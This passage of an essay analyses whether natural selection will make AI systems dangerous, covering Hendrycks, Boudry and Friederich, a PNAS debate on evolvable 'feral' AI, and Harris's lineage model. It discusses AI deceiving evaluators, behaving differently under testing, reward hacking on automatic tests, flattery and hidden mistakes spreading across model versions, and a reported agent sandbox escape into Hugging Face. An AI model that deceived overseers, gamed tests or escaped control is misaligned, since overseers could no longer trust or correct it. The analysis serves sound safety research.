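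He rejects kinship because AI systems are more closely related to each other than to us. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, saying that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. His conclusion still holds, because a person can't carry a variant of an AI system's code. Helping people therefore can't spread the variant through kinship, however similar people and AI systems might be in other ways. But copies of one model could be as closely related as the cloned robots, which cooperated best.

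Hendrycks worries more about group selection. He argues that groups of AI systems that include people will lose to groups without them, unless the people contribute something. He adds that chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop and attack outsiders without mercy. But hostility to outsiders spreads only if it increases the group's share of the next generation, as sabotage did in the case of two competing teams. Hendrycks doesn't show that harming people would have this effect.

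These three mechanisms also leave out the simplest reason for an AI system to help people. If people decide which systems to copy, a helpful system can leave more copies of itself without any kinship or returned favours. This isn't altruism, because both sides benefit. Hendrycks considers making the spread of AI systems depend on people, and compares this to reef-building corals, which shelter algae and receive as much as 90% of the organic material the algae make. But he regards such dependence as artificial, and expects AI systems eventually to evolve a way round it.

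He places his hopes in other measures. Developers can design better training objectives and add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions. Groups of AI systems could jointly restrain any one that tried to seize power, and governments could regulate the industry. He thinks each measure has weaknesses but that several together might work.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that these are only a minimum. They take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and argue that AI development differs in several ways from the typical case in nature.

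Engineers make large changes to AI systems with some idea of their effects, whereas organisms mostly change through small, undirected mutations. Hendrycks's more exact statement of Lewontin's conditions requires inheritance without a built-in bias, which is doubtful when a language model rewrites prompts or code.

Another difference is that organisms inherit most of their traits from one or two parents, but AI developers borrow from anyone. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as family lines mix. Borrowing could weaken one effect of selection but strengthen another. A rival can copy a useful technique without copying the original system's other peculiarities, which did spread when one family line took over the market for silent calculators. But the technique can spread faster, because no company has to wait for its competitors to fail. If the technique makes customers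 dependent, borrowing will make matters worse.

They consider foresight the most important difference. People choose AI systems for traits they want, much as breeders choose animals, and those traits can include obedience and docility. Ruthless competition between candidates doesn't change this, since a breeder who keeps only the gentlest dogs still ends up with gentle dogs. A gene for gentleness is "selfish" in the technical sense that it spreads, but this doesn't make the dog selfish.

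Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. He argues that breeders under competitive pressure can't choose freely. A company that selects for safety may lose to one that selects for profit, so the market determines what the company selects for. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection. He adds that people may be unable to stop using a system once they depend on it.

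Both sides have a point, because selection acts on AI systems inside a company and also on the companies themselves. A company can shape its systems through breeding, but costs and rewards in the market determine whether that kind of breeding lasts. Suppose docile systems earn 5% less than others, and a company's market share grows or shrinks with its earnings. If companies selling docile systems start with half of the market, they will have about 26% of it after 20 rounds, however skilfully they breed their systems. If the law instead costs companies whose systems do harm more than 5% of their earnings on average, the docile systems will gain market share.

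Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, where competition hasn't made the products ruthless. Hendrycks also cites aviation, as an example of successful regulation, and reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. The two points are compatible because airlines compete fiercely, but regulators don't let unsafe aircraft fly, so competition can't favor them.

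The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks about one case. They think the danger would be grave if superintelligent AI systems went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They warned that AI systems capable of evolution might bring about a new major transition, a change on the scale of the origin of multicellular life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly four billion years. According to Quillette, the three researchers also think evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence.

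Their distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios is close to the one between domestic and feral AI, but they are less confident about breeding. They give the reason in a figure from their paper, published by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Farmers have bred animals and plants for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect people's ability to control their reproduction. Developers will probably breed AI systems for cognitive ability, as measured by benchmarks, and this may erode control.

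To see how this might happen, suppose that uncontrollable systems score 10% higher than controllable ones and start as 1% of the population. In each generation, the breeder uses tests to find and remove some of the uncontrollable systems.

| Uncontrollable systems caught per generation | Copies left, relative to a controllable system | Share after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | Almost 0% |
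| 10% | 0.99 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 1.045 | 8% |
| 0% | 1.10 | 54% |

Domestication looks effective in this example. The tests need to catch only a little more than 9% of the uncontrollable systems in each generation, because the breeder can test their descendants again. But the chance of detection may not stay constant. If greater cognitive ability makes a system better at recognising tests, breeding for ability lowers that chance and moves the population down the table. Some uncontrollable variants may also be much harder to detect than others, and the tests will leave those in the population.

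Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July with a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, and the three researchers answered it. He describes the exchange in a later essay, *What Does AI Want?* One dispute is about testing. According to Boudry, the researchers replied that people will inevitably evaluate complex evolvable systems "phenotypically", meaning by their behaviour instead of their inner workings. He agrees that this carries some risk, but points out that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics.

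The comparison with dogs is less reassuring than it seems, because a dog that bites usually does so where someone can see it. Ofria was also a breeder, in that he controlled which mutants survived, yet his digital organisms evolved to behave differently while he was testing them, even though they were far simpler than any dog.

The second dispute is about deception. According to the reply, deception already emerges from training and could give AI systems leverage over people. Boudry answers that this is only the appearance of deception. A moth whose wings mislead predators also has no conscious intentions, but its genes spread if the trick works. He argues that once a language model is in use, its future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

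Boudry's claim that a feedback loop is missing seems true of a single conversation but doubtful for a line of models. If customers prefer a model that flatters them or hides its mistakes, its developer has a reason to build the next version from it, and rivals have a reason to imitate it. Each running copy may disappear without descendants, but the traits that made it popular can return in the next version. This is a feedback loop, though its strength is an empirical question because a developer can also notice the flattery and train it away.

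Boudry also warns against equating the "goals" of AI systems with the drives of evolved animals. He argues that an animal has a lasting impulse to preserve itself, whereas a language model does nothing until someone gives it a task. This counts against stories in which an AI system suddenly wants to rule the world, but selection can still favour harmful behaviour without such a drive, as the silent calculators showed.

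The original paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI systems have always been under human control. The reply said he had misread the comparison, which was about taking precautions against known routes to disaster. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes before the pandemic, and he doesn't expect anyone to foresee exactly which feral AI systems would cause trouble.

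He is also wary of the precautionary principle, because delaying a useful technology can lead to deaths. But he supports the three researchers' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild, so the two sides agree on the most practical question.

Boudry finds some comfort in biology about what would happen if such agents escaped. Parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, and viruses often become less lethal, partly because parasites need hosts, as they did in Tierra. Feral AI systems would need computers and electricity, and at first the people who maintain them. If they later found another way to keep the machines running, the comparison would no longer offer much reassurance.

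### Who controls the copying in 2026

Harris wrote in April 2026 that AI systems play a "substantial and increasing role" in designing their successors, but that people still control the computers and decide what to run. An AI system may therefore supply much of the variation while its developer does the selecting. By this account, AI development is still in the breeder scenario.

Control over computers isn't always complete. A commenter on Boudry's essay pointed to a July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commenter saw this as clear evidence that the line between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed.

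The incident shows that agents can act in places their developer never intended. To evolve in the wild, they would also have to make lasting copies of themselves that vary and pass on their differences, and some kinds would have to spread faster than others. A break-in doesn't establish any of this, but an agent that can obtain computing power without permission has overcome one of the main obstacles.

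It also isn't always obvious what would be copied. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who notes that one AI "system" may consist of dozens of models, which software starts for a short task and then shuts down. Selection could act on the models' weights, on their instructions or on the program that connects them. Anyone writing a ban on self-replicating agents would have to specify which of these it covers.

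### A tree of self-designed programs

Harris models AI systems that write their successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. A program's fitness is the computing power that people give to its descendants. People don't control which successors a program suggests.

In standard biological models, mutations can go back and forth between a limited number of genotypes. Harris replaces this with a tree that branches forever and in which no program appears twice, because there are so many possible programs that returning to an old one by chance is practically impossible. One terabyte of memory can hold any of about 7 × 10^2,408,239,965,311 different programs.

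Fitness need not rise in such a tree. Suppose every program designs exactly one successor, which is slightly worse than itself. In this model, people can select only among the successors that programs design, so they have no better option and fitness may fall to zero.

A program's fitness is also a poor guide to how fit its descendants will be. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

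| Generations later | Size of A's lineage | Size of B's lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 |

A looks three times as good at the start, but after ten generations its lineage makes up only 0.6% of the total. Harris measures this long-run success with a *lineage exponent*:

*g* = lim *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*), as *s* goes to infinity

Here *Z*(*s*) is the size of the lineage after *s* generations, so *g* is the average factor by which the lineage grows in each generation over the long run. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. (Some lineages fluctuate so wildly that they have no single exponent, and Harris then uses an upper and a lower one.)

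A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. It can be lower. If every exponent exists, any branch whose exponent falls below the first program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which each program has two successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit, and the size of the change halves with every generation. The first program has a fitness of 1 and its successors have 1.5 and 0.5. The successors of the 1.5 program have 1.75 and 1.25. The program with 1.25 is fitter than the first program, but its lineage dies out because its descendants can never exceed 1.5, while those of its sibling can approach 2.

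A developer who keeps whichever AI model scores best today may therefore discard a line that would have done better later. Benchmarks can't measure a lineage exponent, because it depends on successors that don't exist yet. The theoretical model also implies that long-run selection favours systems that are good at designing successors, even if they are mediocre at everything else.

### When fitness reaches its maximum

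Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, *η*, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies.

Locking works because it preserves good designs. When a very fit program appears, some of its offspring are locked copies, which multiply at its full fitness even if its other successors are worse. This resembles an evolutionary algorithm that always keeps its best member. But locked copies never design anything new, and they eventually take over almost the entire population. A developer who followed this method exactly would therefore end up with excellent systems, nearly all of which had stopped improving themselves.

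A weaker condition is that every program has at least a chance *η* of producing a successor no less fit than itself. The long-run geometric average of the population's mean fitness then can't settle below *η* times the maximum fitness. If *η* is 0.1 and the maximum is 10, that floor is only 1. Mean fitness can also keep rising and falling forever.

If fitness has no upper limit, even locking doesn't keep bad programs rare. One program may be so fit that its offspring outnumber all earlier programs, even though most of those offspring are useless. The share of the population with zero fitness could then at times be almost 1 − *η*.

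Programs can have high average fitness and still be unsafe. Harris points out that if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, the expected harm could be enormous even if bad programs become rare.

### If deception adds to fitness

Harris next supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two independently evolving parts, one from its real capability and the other from deceiving the people who evaluate it. If fitness is limited and locking holds, selection then pushes both parts to their highest reachable values.

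For example, a capable and honest program might have a fitness of 5, while deception raises an equally capable program's fitness to 8. If they start in equal numbers and copy themselves exactly, the honest programs make up less than 1% of the population after ten generations. Evaluators might be pleased because the remaining programs are very capable, but selecting for capability did nothing to remove the deceptive ones.

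This result depends heavily on the assumption that programs lose no capability by deceiving evaluators. If a program had to give up more than 3 points of capability to gain 3 points from deception, honest programs would win. Evaluators can also remove every program they catch deceiving them. In this example, the deceptive program loses its advantage once they catch more than 37.5% of its copies in each generation. That is much harder than catching 9%, and the threshold is higher because deception adds so many more points here. Reducing the reward for deception may therefore be easier than improving detection.

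Harris's model also leaves out most of what made cooperation possible in the earlier experiments. The programs don't communicate, form alliances or respond to each other's behaviour, and they can't combine their designs. The model therefore can't show whether AI systems that design themselves would cooperate with each other or with people.

### Are objective criteria safer?

Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. If people's opinions don't affect which systems get computing power, a system gains nothing by misleading them. He concedes that systems could still exploit the criteria.

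The earlier experiments show that this concession is serious. GenProg's empty lists and the cache policies that kept every token earned their scores on automatic tests, with no human judge. In the arithmetic market, the charge for tokens was an objective measure, and it selected for agents that were usually wrong.

Objective tests can even select for something very close to deception, as Ofria's did. The test results misled him about his organisms, although the organisms hadn't evolved to influence anyone's opinion. Harris makes the narrower claim that objective criteria remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators. That may well be right, but the people relying on the results could still be misled.

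The proposal is most promising where a computer can check everything people want from the result. A program can check whether a formal mathematical proof is valid, for example, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the system that produced it was honest. Much of what people want from an AI assistant is harder to define. The number of customer complaints is an objective measure, but a system can lower it either by solving problems or by making complaints difficult to submit.

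People can also help without choosing which systems to copy. A developer could select on objective scores and ask people to examine a sample of the winners for exploits. If the developer used the findings only to repair the scoring rule, a system would gain little by fooling the examiners. But this separation is hard to maintain, because a company that finds an exploit in its best system will probably refuse to release that system. Systems that fool the examiners would then have an advantage again, though only at release.
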